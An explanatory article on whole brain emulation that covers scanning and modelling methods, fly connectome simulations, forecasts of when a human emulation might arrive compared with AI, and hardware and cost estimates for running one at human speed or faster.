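# Whole Brain Emulation: How Far Uploaded Human Minds Could Be Sped Up or Enhanced, and What That Would Change Compared with AI

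## What is a whole brain emulation, and how does it differ from AI built from scratch?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic method, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail and then build software that models it faithfully enough to behave in essentially the same way on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human brain. People also call an emulation an upload or, following the economist Robin Hanson, an "em".

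An emulation reproduces the internal workings that cause a system's outputs, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist would find the memory where the brain stored it or report that there was none. Even a recording of everything a person sees and does would not be enough to build an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom put such a recording at under 2 × 10^14 bits, compared with at least 10^14 synaptic strengths in the brain. That is less than two bits per connection, before accounting for which cells it joins.

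AI built from scratch, which the literature calls de novo AI, is designed or trained without copying a particular brain. Today's chatbots and coding agents are all examples. An emulation would instead copy a particular person's brain, such as that of a research chemist who agrees to a scan.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell. It takes in signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal out along another fibre, the axon. That signal is a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron a little closer to firing or further from it. The size of the push is the synapse's strength.

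The strengths of connections between neurons change with use, and these changes can last from a fraction of a second to years. This plasticity is how a brain learns and remembers, so much of what makes the chemist good at chemistry lies in which of her neurons connect and how strongly.

### Scanning, modelling, running

Sandberg and Bostrom's proposed scan would destroy the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, probably with an electron microscope. The finest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Scanning a living brain looks close to hopeless. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive method that Sandberg and Bostrom thought might work even in principle, and the diffusion of water molecules stops it from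 resolving anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of those axons.

In the second step, software turns the scan into a model. It traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the parameters that govern how each one responds. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. The parameter estimates are the weak point, because electron microscopy shows shape well but chemistry badly. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore pair the scan with recordings of living brains, which they use to set the model's parameters and check the finished model. They list inferring function directly from structure among the field's unsolved problems.

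The computer then runs the model in time steps, often 0.1 milliseconds of brain time each. At each step, it works out every neuron's new state from the old state and the spikes that have just arrived. The model also needs a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated room. As evidence, Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed mental deficits within a few days. They also note that the spinal cord does some learning of its own, so a chemist emulated without hers might spend months of her own time effectively paralysed while her brain adapted to a generic replacement. Including the cord would add little computation, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

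In a talk on his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that if an emulation had hands, eyes, ears and a mouth attached, you could talk to it and it might talk back. You would have to persuade it that it was the emulation, because its last memory would be of being the human about to be scanned.

### How much detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which someone could model a brain, adapting a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

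| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
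| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

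Models lower in the table require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. Basic mechanics is well understood, but simulating every molecule in a brain would take an impractical amount of hardware. A level 1 model might need little computing power, but no one knows what each brain region computes. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put the right level between 4 and 6. Two thought something coarser would do, and two thought the first emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9.

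Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means there is some level below which the details stop mattering to the behaviour above. They accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Computers have one, so an emulator of an old games console can reproduce its bits and ignore the currents in its chips. Predicting a turbulent fluid, however, requires simulating the small eddies too, because it has no such level. Nobody knows whether the brain has one. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's sensory decision, which shows that small disturbances sometimes spread, though it does not show that molecular ones do.

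### Copying a mind and designing one

In an essay for the magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson argues for emulation by comparing it to porting software. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works, while writing a replacement from scratch takes far more insight. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small parts, meaning how a neuron or synapse changes when signals reach it. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the same idea. If rhythmic activity across the brain turns out to matter for thought, they expect a correct model of the parts to produce it, whether or not the model's builders know what it is for.

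Builders of an emulation would still need theory to decide which data matter, a point Mandelbaum (2022) presses in *Everything and More*. If the wiring diagram holds everything relevant, emulation is an enormous engineering job with a foreseeable end, but if the brain's chemistry matters independently of the wiring, it is much less clear how to proceed.

The porting comparison is also out of date. Hanson compared emulation with a programmer writing human-level intelligence by hand, which he thought might be among the hardest design tasks anyone faces. Developers now mostly train AI instead, automatically adjusting the connections in a large network of artificial neurons using vast amounts of text and practice problems. The network gains abilities that nobody designed and nobody can fully explain. Because trained AI can also be built with limited understanding of how it works, emulation's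 advantage here is much smaller than it looked in 1994 or 2008.

The other differences are more robust. The emulated chemist's abilities come from evolution and her education, and emulation copies them all together, including her common sense and bad habits. A trained system's abilities depend on its data and training, and it can be far better than any chemist at one task and oddly poor at another. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarizes Bostrom's view that an AI's mind might in general be very unlike a human one.

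The emulated chemist also starts out with the original chemist's values, without anyone having to specify them. Her developers' only choice was whom to scan. An AI built from scratch gets its values, or whatever plays that role, from what its developers reward and from its training text, and the result can differ from what they intended. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, thinks it quite possible that only a narrow range of goals would lead to outcomes people would welcome. An accurate emulation starts with human goals, good or bad, but a poor one may not. Grace notes that a low-fidelity copy might manage some human tasks and be alien in other respects.

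Sotala expects AI to be easier to modify than an emulation, because its designers can build it with modification in mind and it could even read its own design documents. This argument fits hand-written programs better than trained networks, whose inner connections are nearly as hard to read as synapses. But developers can train a network again in a different way, while nobody can rerun the childhood of the person who was emulated.

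### Speed, copies and tweaks

An emulation's operators can change how the software runs, how many copies of it run, and what it contains. People often blur these three kinds of change together when they talk about "enhanced uploads", but each has very different requirements.

At human speed, a model with 0.1-millisecond time steps needs 10,000 updates every second. If the operators supply enough hardware for 100,000, the same model runs ten times faster, and the chemist lives through ten years of subjective time for each calendar year. An hour-long reaction in a real laboratory takes ten hours from her point of view. Doubling an emulation's speed takes about twice the computing power and about the same memory, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, so she needs about ten times the computing power but little extra memory.

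Now the operators run ten copies of her, each at ten times human speed. The copies start with identical skills and memories and drift apart as their experiences differ. Together they do a hundred years of work per calendar year, using a hundred times the processing and ten times the memory of one chemist at human speed, but each lives through only ten of those years. Copies therefore can't fully replace speed. Ten copies at human speed and one chemist at ten times human speed both supply ten years of labour a year. The fast chemist can follow a chain of ideas in which each depends on the last. The ten copies can read ten literatures at once, but they have to keep each other informed and probably share blind spots.

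A tweak is a modest change to the emulation's settings or structure, made without a full understanding of how the brain produces thought. The operators might adjust the model's synapses the way a stimulant drug would. If the original emulation works, a faster run or an exact copy should work too, because the model is the same. A tweak changes the model, so it could have unintended effects. A tweaked chemist might concentrate for longer but become worse at spotting doubtful results, or come to care less about her colleagues. An unintended change in values like this is called value drift, and it could also happen over a long subjective time without any tweak.

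Speed and copying do make tweaks easier to test. The operators could alter only one of the ten chemists, give all ten the same problems, and observe ten subjective years of after-effects in one calendar year. Sotala, drawing on work by Carl Shulman, describes doing this with thousands or even millions of copies and deleting those that turn out no better. It may not be acceptable to treat copies of a person this way. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes for his forecasts that emulations can be copied and run at many speeds but altered only through "a limited set of tweaks", because brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive.

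Philosophers dispute whether such an emulation would be conscious, and whether any of the ten copies would be the chemist herself. Mandelbaum argues that whether a wiring diagram is enough depends on one's theory of consciousness, since a belief might be nothing more than the role it plays, but this seems less likely for the experience of seeing green. Most questions about speed and enhancement are about what an emulation can do, so their answers don't depend on these disputes.

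### A short history

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually replacing the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave it its modern form. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described a surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain with software, about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient presses a button to compare the simulated neurons with the real ones. Afterwards the patient turns a dial marked "speed" and thinks a thousand times faster. The revised 1978 text already includes copying and self-modification. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, adapted from his book *Mind Children*, added that boredom might incapacitate anyone running that fast, so delaying the onset of boredom would be among the first changes worth making.

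Hanson's 1994 essay moved the subject from surgery to economics by asking what happens to wages once workers can be copied. The 2007 Oxford workshop and the resulting roadmap dealt with microscopes, cell models and computing power, and deliberately left out society and philosophy. *The Age of Em* then worked out an entire society of emulations. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but found that Hanson's reasoning from it lacked rigour. The premise that has fared worst since is Hanson's expectation that AI built from scratch would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when the first emulations arrived.

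## How close is human brain emulation, and could it still come before advanced AI?

By December 2026, nobody had emulated a human brain, a mouse brain or, by a strict standard, even a fly's. AI built from scratch writes software, proves new theorems and does a growing share of its developers' research. Emulation is clearly behind, but it isn't obvious how far behind or whether anything could put it ahead. The fruit fly best shows the state of the work because its brain is the largest anyone has fully mapped.

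### A fly brain that runs on a computer

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of one adult female fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing, about 19 minutes per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a computer simulation. (Drosophila is the fruit fly's scientific name.) Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron that connects to it spikes, it receives an input proportional to the number of synapses between the two, which raises its voltage if the other neuron is excitatory and lowers it if the other is inhibitory. The input fades over about 5 milliseconds while the voltage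 leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds.

Only the wiring comes from measurements of this fly. A machine-learning program inferred from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same voltages and time constants, taken from earlier fly studies. They tuned only one number, the strength per synapse, until the model's sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding muscle's motor neuron about as strongly as expected.

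When those sugar neurons fire, activity spreads through the network to MN9, the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube, as happens in a real fly that tastes sugar. The model's response depends on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with all of them for the true map.

Of the 164 model predictions that researchers could test in living flies, 91% were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability because it includes an experiment in which most neuron types had no effect. Researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the feeding tube moved. The model was right about 101 types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. Without this experiment, the overall score is 84%. Still, 10 of the 11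 types that the model predicted would move the tube did so. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding.

Some of the model's mistakes come from what it leaves out. Its neurons never fire unless something drives them, so inhibition has no background activity to suppress. This probably explains why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitor. It also missed a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits.

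The model can't learn either. Each connection's strength is fixed at the synapse count multiplied by the strength of one synapse. A taste of sugar alters only the voltages and the fading pushes, which settle back once the activity dies down, so the thousandth taste has the same effect as the first. Real flies do learn; for instance, a male remembers being rejected by a female. To add learning, the modellers would need a rule for how each kind of synapse changes with activity, which a map made once from a dead brain doesn't contain.

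### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the work as an integration of existing models.

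The brain is the 2024 model, and the body is a published simulation with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with simulated sugar or dust switches on the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and software reads the firing of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them steer, for example, and another sets the forward speed. Walking controllers then turn those commands into leg movements. The controllers came from the published body model, already trained to imitate real flies, and Eon's team modified them slightly.

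As before, the wiring is therefore measured and the behaviour of the neurons is assumed, but Eon added the connection to the body. A fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon used a handful and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The system also includes a model of fly vision, which Eon describes as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

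About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained a small network between the two until the body walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the experiment. The worm has about 300 neurons and no legs, so a realistic walk isn't good evidence that the brain model controlling the body is accurate. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in the way Eon did it might make it walk too. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

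The criticism applies more to walking, which comes mostly from the trained controllers, than to feeding and grooming. The feeding and grooming circuits passed tests in living flies in 2024, and the model's feeding response almost disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled its connection strengths. *The cyborg fly* (2026) similarly reports that reflexes still work with engineered actuators, while coordination needs stand-ins. *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), a November 2026 review in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system as of mid-October.

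Eon's fly also had no nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* challenged the company over this omission. The FlyWire map covers only the brain. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*) and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*).

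This is a map of the fly's wiring rather than a running model, so it contains no tuned synapse strengths or hand-picked connections. The cell shapes and synapses come from microscope images, and experts checked the tracing and sorted the cells into types. Modellers could now try replacing trained walking controllers with the fly's own leg circuits, though they would still have to work out how the motor neurons drive the muscles. With both a male and a female map, researchers can also start measuring how much wiring varies between individuals. Emulating a particular person, such as the chemist, would require capturing these individual differences.

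### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The main obstacle to emulating one is missing data rather than computing power. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan because no one has mapped the actual connections of a whole human brain. Making that map starts with scanning a brain in finer detail.

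The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, well over a million times as much, although newer compression software can shrink such images up to 128-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a whole brain within a decade at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

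Firmer cost estimates exist for the mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that these figures once made emulation seem absurd to him. He now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough.

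Schons gives three reasons for the drop:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its size with a polymer, so light microscopes can image it instead of electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so software can match up the broken pieces of a cell.
- PATHFINDER, a Google tool, checks about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced tissue an hour.

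The new estimate is still a projection. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, one fifty-thousandth of the whole. At the quoted speed, PATHFINDER would take about 7.4 million hours to check an entire mouse brain, so a great many copies would have to run at once. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If costs grew in proportion and nothing got cheaper, one human brain would cost about $240 billion by the new estimate and at least $17 trillion by Wellcome's.

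Tracing neurons is the second obstacle. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, so almost all human checking would have to be eliminated. The time needed has fallen quickly, from about 11 person-hours per neuron in a 2018 reconstruction of 120 fly neurons to 19 minutes in FlyWire. The full cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even $100 per neuron comes to $8.6 trillion for a human brain, but tracing is a pattern-recognition task with plenty of corrected examples for training, the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest.

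A perfect wiring map would still leave out how each synapse acts, which depends partly on the types of receptor in the receiving cell. Receptors are proteins that respond to the chemical released at the synapse, and electron microscopes show them badly. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but when a team activated its neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some chemicals act outside synapses. OpenWorm, a community project that began building a simulated worm in 2011, had managed only basic crawling by 2025.

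Researchers could fill the gap in two ways, but neither is ready for a human brain. One is to label the proteins directly. Expansion microscopy has already shown more than 20 of them in a single mouse sample, though nobody has done this across a whole mammalian brain. The other is to record living neurons and fit the model to the recordings. The best methods record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, because light can't resolve single cells much more than a millimetre deep. Recordings in people cover hundreds of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably remain impossible, so they propose learning how structure determines function in flies and fish and applying the result to bigger brains.

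The evidence that this could work comes from fly vision. Modellers took the measured wiring of the visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved like real ones, and according to Troitsky Variant, its predictions agreed with about 25 independent studies. But motion detection is one well-defined task, and nobody can write down the task that a chemist's whole brain performs, so it's unclear what a modeller would train a model of that brain to do.

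The rules of plasticity are the obstacle researchers know least about. A scan captures one moment, so researchers have to find these rules in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial plasticity data for larval zebrafish, a small transparent fish that is otherwise among the easiest animals to record. In every species they studied, recordings cover at most about a hundredth of a lifetime. Later, in September 2026, a team led by Columbia University combined a map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. It covers a single circuit that predicts sensory signals.

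Plasticity also matters more for fast emulations than for slow ones. If the emulated chemist ran at ten times human speed, an error in her learning rule too small to notice in an afternoon's test would have ten years of her subjective time to distort her memories and values between annual checks. If her operators froze her synapses to avoid this, she would keep what she knew when she was scanned but form no lasting new memories, which would make her a poor researcher at any speed.

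### When forecasters expect it

In 2014, Sandberg, the co-author of the 2008 roadmap, tried to estimate when emulation would arrive. He used a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result to produce a range of outcomes. His inputs included the computing power an emulation would need, the growth of computing, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. The middle of the range was around 2060. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because Sandberg made it before anyone had mapped an adult fly's brain and before AI did most of the tracing. Its structure still makes sense because an emulation can't run until every ingredient is available. For example, cheap computing doesn't help if nobody knows the brain's learning rules.

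Recent forecasts rest on judgement. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle, where a co-author of the 2025 *State of Brain Emulation* report works, published an article about the report. The article estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away and a human one is "a few decades away". Schons finds it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. He bases this on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and conversations with over 50 researchers.

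These two forecasts share so many authors and so much evidence that they amount to one opinion. It is well informed, but it comes from people who chose to work on emulation, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own field's goals. The nearer forecasts will be the first test. If nobody has built a convincing fly emulation by about 2034, one that learns and uses its own neurons to control a body, a human emulation by mid-century will look much less likely.

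Eon is far more ambitious. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, and Schons optimistically estimates that the map alone would take five years. Eon would have to produce it much faster than that or infer most of the connections, and a model with inferred connections would be closer to a simulation of mice in general than to an emulation of one mouse.

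Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed experts on when computers might have subjective experience. Respondents mostly expected trained AI systems to have it before brain emulations do. The survey is about consciousness, so it is weak evidence of when an emulation could do useful work.

Emulation is far behind AI on any of these forecasts. Trained AI systems already do some research work that would take a skilled person days, and they are improving every few months. The most advanced emulation project has a simulated fly that can't learn and relies on trained software for much of its walking. If a human emulation is three decades away, it would come first only if AI stalled short of general human ability until the 2050s, and nothing in AI's recent progress suggests that it will.

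### Could emulation still come first?

A halt to AI development would be the most direct way for human brain emulation to come first. On current forecasts, the halt would have to last for decades and hold in every country able to train large models. It would also have to exempt tools like PATHFINDER, because tracing neurons depends on AI. Limits on large data centres would slow both technologies, since a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre to itself, according to the Allen Institute. A halt on general-purpose AI that left specialised tools and hardware alone would favour emulation most, but it would be harder to enforce because the same chips could train the banned systems.

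Far larger funding is easier to imagine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The main American programme for mapping brain connections began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years, and Eon's seed round in December 2025 raised $3.5 million. A few billion dollars would therefore transform the field. (Whether anyone should spend it for safety's sake is a separate question.)

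Extra money would speed up some steps much more than others. Scanning and tracing can run in parallel, so twice as many microscopes image a brain about twice as fast. Research into plasticity is harder to speed up, because each experiment depends on the results of the last one and animals take time to learn. A well-funded, well-run programme might finish a map of a mouse brain in the early 2030s and a working mouse emulation some years later. The *State of Brain Emulation* report predicts that a mouse emulation will trigger massive investment in emulating human brains, so the largest sums might not arrive until then. AI already attracts far more money and talent, so extra funding for emulation looks unlikely to close a gap of decades unless AI progress slows.

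AI could also do the neuroscience. It has already removed most of the labour from tracing, and research agents could design experiments, write simulation code and search for the rules linking a synapse's structure to its strength. This could considerably shorten the decades of work that remain. But an AI able to work out how human brains learn, with little help from people, would be advanced AI by most definitions, so on this route emulation would come after advanced AI, perhaps soon after.

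How soon emulation arrives depends partly on work that intelligence can't skip, such as building the microscopes, preparing the tissue and watching living animals learn. Better methods would reduce these delays. Expansion microscopy, for example, has already imaged a whole mouse brain in 24 hours per colour channel, though too coarsely to trace every neuron. The gap between advanced AI and emulation might shrink to a few years if AI systems found a much faster way to scan and had the factories to build the equipment. If scanning still needed thousands of specialised machines, the gap could easily be ten years or more.

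Emulation could most plausibly come first if governments halted the development of general-purpose AI at roughly its present level for a decade or two and used existing systems to study brains. Current AI is probably good enough to speed up tracing and modelling a great deal, and a halt would give the slower experiments time to finish. This would require lasting international agreement of a kind that doesn't exist today, and a decision to fund emulation during the halt. Without a halt, the first emulated people will most likely wake up in a world that already has advanced AI.

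## How fast could the first emulated human brain run?

On present hardware, a first human emulation could in principle run at about human speed, or a few times faster. It would need tens of thousands of AI chips and cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. No simulation of that size has come close to real time. The speed and cost estimates depend on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the model chosen.

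### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the computing resources that two models need. The simpler one uses neurons much like those in the 2024 fly simulation. The more detailed one splits each neuron into five compartments, so a dendrite and the cell body can have different voltages, and it tracks the ion channels in each compartment. Its synapses weaken when they fire rapidly and then recover. The detailed model is the safer guide, because some of the brain's computation probably happens in the dendrites.

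The sum starts from 86 billion neurons, about 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 time steps a second. In the detailed model one neuron takes about 345 operations per step, or 3.45 million a second. One synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second. The totals are:

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 operations per second

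Together they come to about 1.4 × 10^19, and synapses account for 98% of it. Each synapse takes little computation, but there are nearly 2,000 for every neuron.

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Its advertised peak speed comes from circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which suit neural networks but not a brain's scattered connections. Its ordinary circuits perform about 67 trillion operations per second, so the detailed model would need roughly 210,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the model's needs with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s owned by the AI company xAI. They put the cluster's theoretical speed at over 10^20 operations per second, seven times what the model needs, but its ordinary circuits alone would supply only about half of what the model needs.

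### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of those synapse updates are unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires perhaps one to five times a second, so a typical synapse receives only a few spikes in 10,000 steps. Between spikes, its state decays along a known curve. If the next spike arrives 800 milliseconds after the last, the software can skip the 8,000 updates in between and calculate the current state directly. This requires three exponentials and a little bookkeeping, or about 100 operations. At one spike a second, each synapse then needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

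The computation for the whole brain falls by much less than 800-fold, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and still need an update at every step. The synapses' share falls to 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, but the neurons' share stays at 3 × 10^17, so the total drops about 44-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the reduction as several orders of magnitude even for the detailed model, but with neurons that need this much computation, it can't exceed about 47-fold, however rarely the synapses update. They also warn that the gain shrinks in dense, active networks, where managing the events adds computation of its own.

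About 5,000 H100s could now do the arithmetic.

### Why memory sets the size of the machine

The computer must also store the state of every synapse, including its strength, its target neuron and how depleted it is. At 16 bytes per synapse, this takes 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes 34,000 chips, seven times as many as are needed for the arithmetic. The table gives the number of H100s needed to run at human speed under each constraint, with neurons firing once a second on average.

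| Constraint | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data between memory and processor | 9 million | 4,000 at peak efficiency; 12,000–36,000 at realistic efficiency |
| Storing the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' models leave out long-term plasticity. Adding it roughly doubles the data stored for each synapse and brings total storage to about 5.4 petabytes, as much fast memory as El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has. Storing some of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 cuts this to about 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce that to 20,000 chips, or 10,000 if the deletion is aggressive.

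The lower two figures are less reliable because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing half or more of its synapses. The emulated chemist may also need the weak synapses to store what she learns next, and the scan was partly meant to record their individual strengths. If no synapses are deleted, the estimate stays at 40,000.

At a typical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the full range is $20,000 to $80,000. Running the chemist continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. A cluster the size of Colossus could run two to ten people like her.

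Waiting for better chips helps less than it might seem, because an emulation needs fast memory and fast links between chips, and both improve more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues note that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the links between chips.

### The time-step budget

An emulation running at human speed has 100 microseconds of real time to finish each 0.1-millisecond step. At a speed-up of N it has 100/N microseconds. Within that time the chips must update every neuron, deliver the spikes to the synapses and pass on any spikes that other chips need.

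In a fleet of 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, one step takes 1.5 billion operations. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do at most about 130 trillion operations a second, so the neurons alone take 11 microseconds per step. To run at five times human speed, the chip must finish each step in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. By this estimate, the fleet could run at about five times human speed.

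That estimate assumes the chips reach their peak rate, which brain simulations rarely do. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen that sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly 1% of the combined peak of the 18,432 nodes it used. Its neurons were much simpler than the five-compartment kind, and it spent much of its time fetching data. Five-compartment neurons would keep the processors busier, but even at a third of peak they would take 34 microseconds per step, and the speed-up would fall below 3.

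Memory traffic looks like an even tighter limit. Each arriving spike makes a chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes for every synapse it reaches. At five times human speed, each of the 20,000 chips would have to move about 2.7 terabytes a second, and its memory can deliver at most 3. Reads and writes scattered across memory typically achieve 10–30% of that maximum. Deleting nearly half the synapses would cut the traffic by nearly half, which would let the chips run the brain at between one and three times human speed. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) likewise identifies delivering spikes to their targets as the main obstacle to speeding up large networks of simple neurons, ahead of updating the neurons and communicating between nodes.

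The traffic also grows with the firing rate. Neurons in a standard model of cortex fire about three times per second, and the traffic would triple if the whole brain fired at that rate. Human speed is therefore a better guess for this fleet, and five times human speed is its upper limit.

### Would more chips help?

This is the speed of the smallest machine that can hold the brain, because memory requirements set the number of chips at 20,000. A bigger machine would have more computing power and memory bandwidth for each neuron. With 100,000 chips, each would hold 860,000 neurons and could update them in about 2.3 microseconds. The machine would cost five times as much per hour, but if the emulation also ran five times faster, each hour of the chemist's subjective time would cost the same.

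Adding chips speeds up an emulation until they spend most of their time exchanging spikes, and the evidence on when that happens is mixed. When Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim's whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran almost four times as fast, at 94% of perfect scaling. A model half the size reached 93% with four times the nodes but only 71% with eight times the nodes, because each node had so little left to compute that it finished before the communication did.

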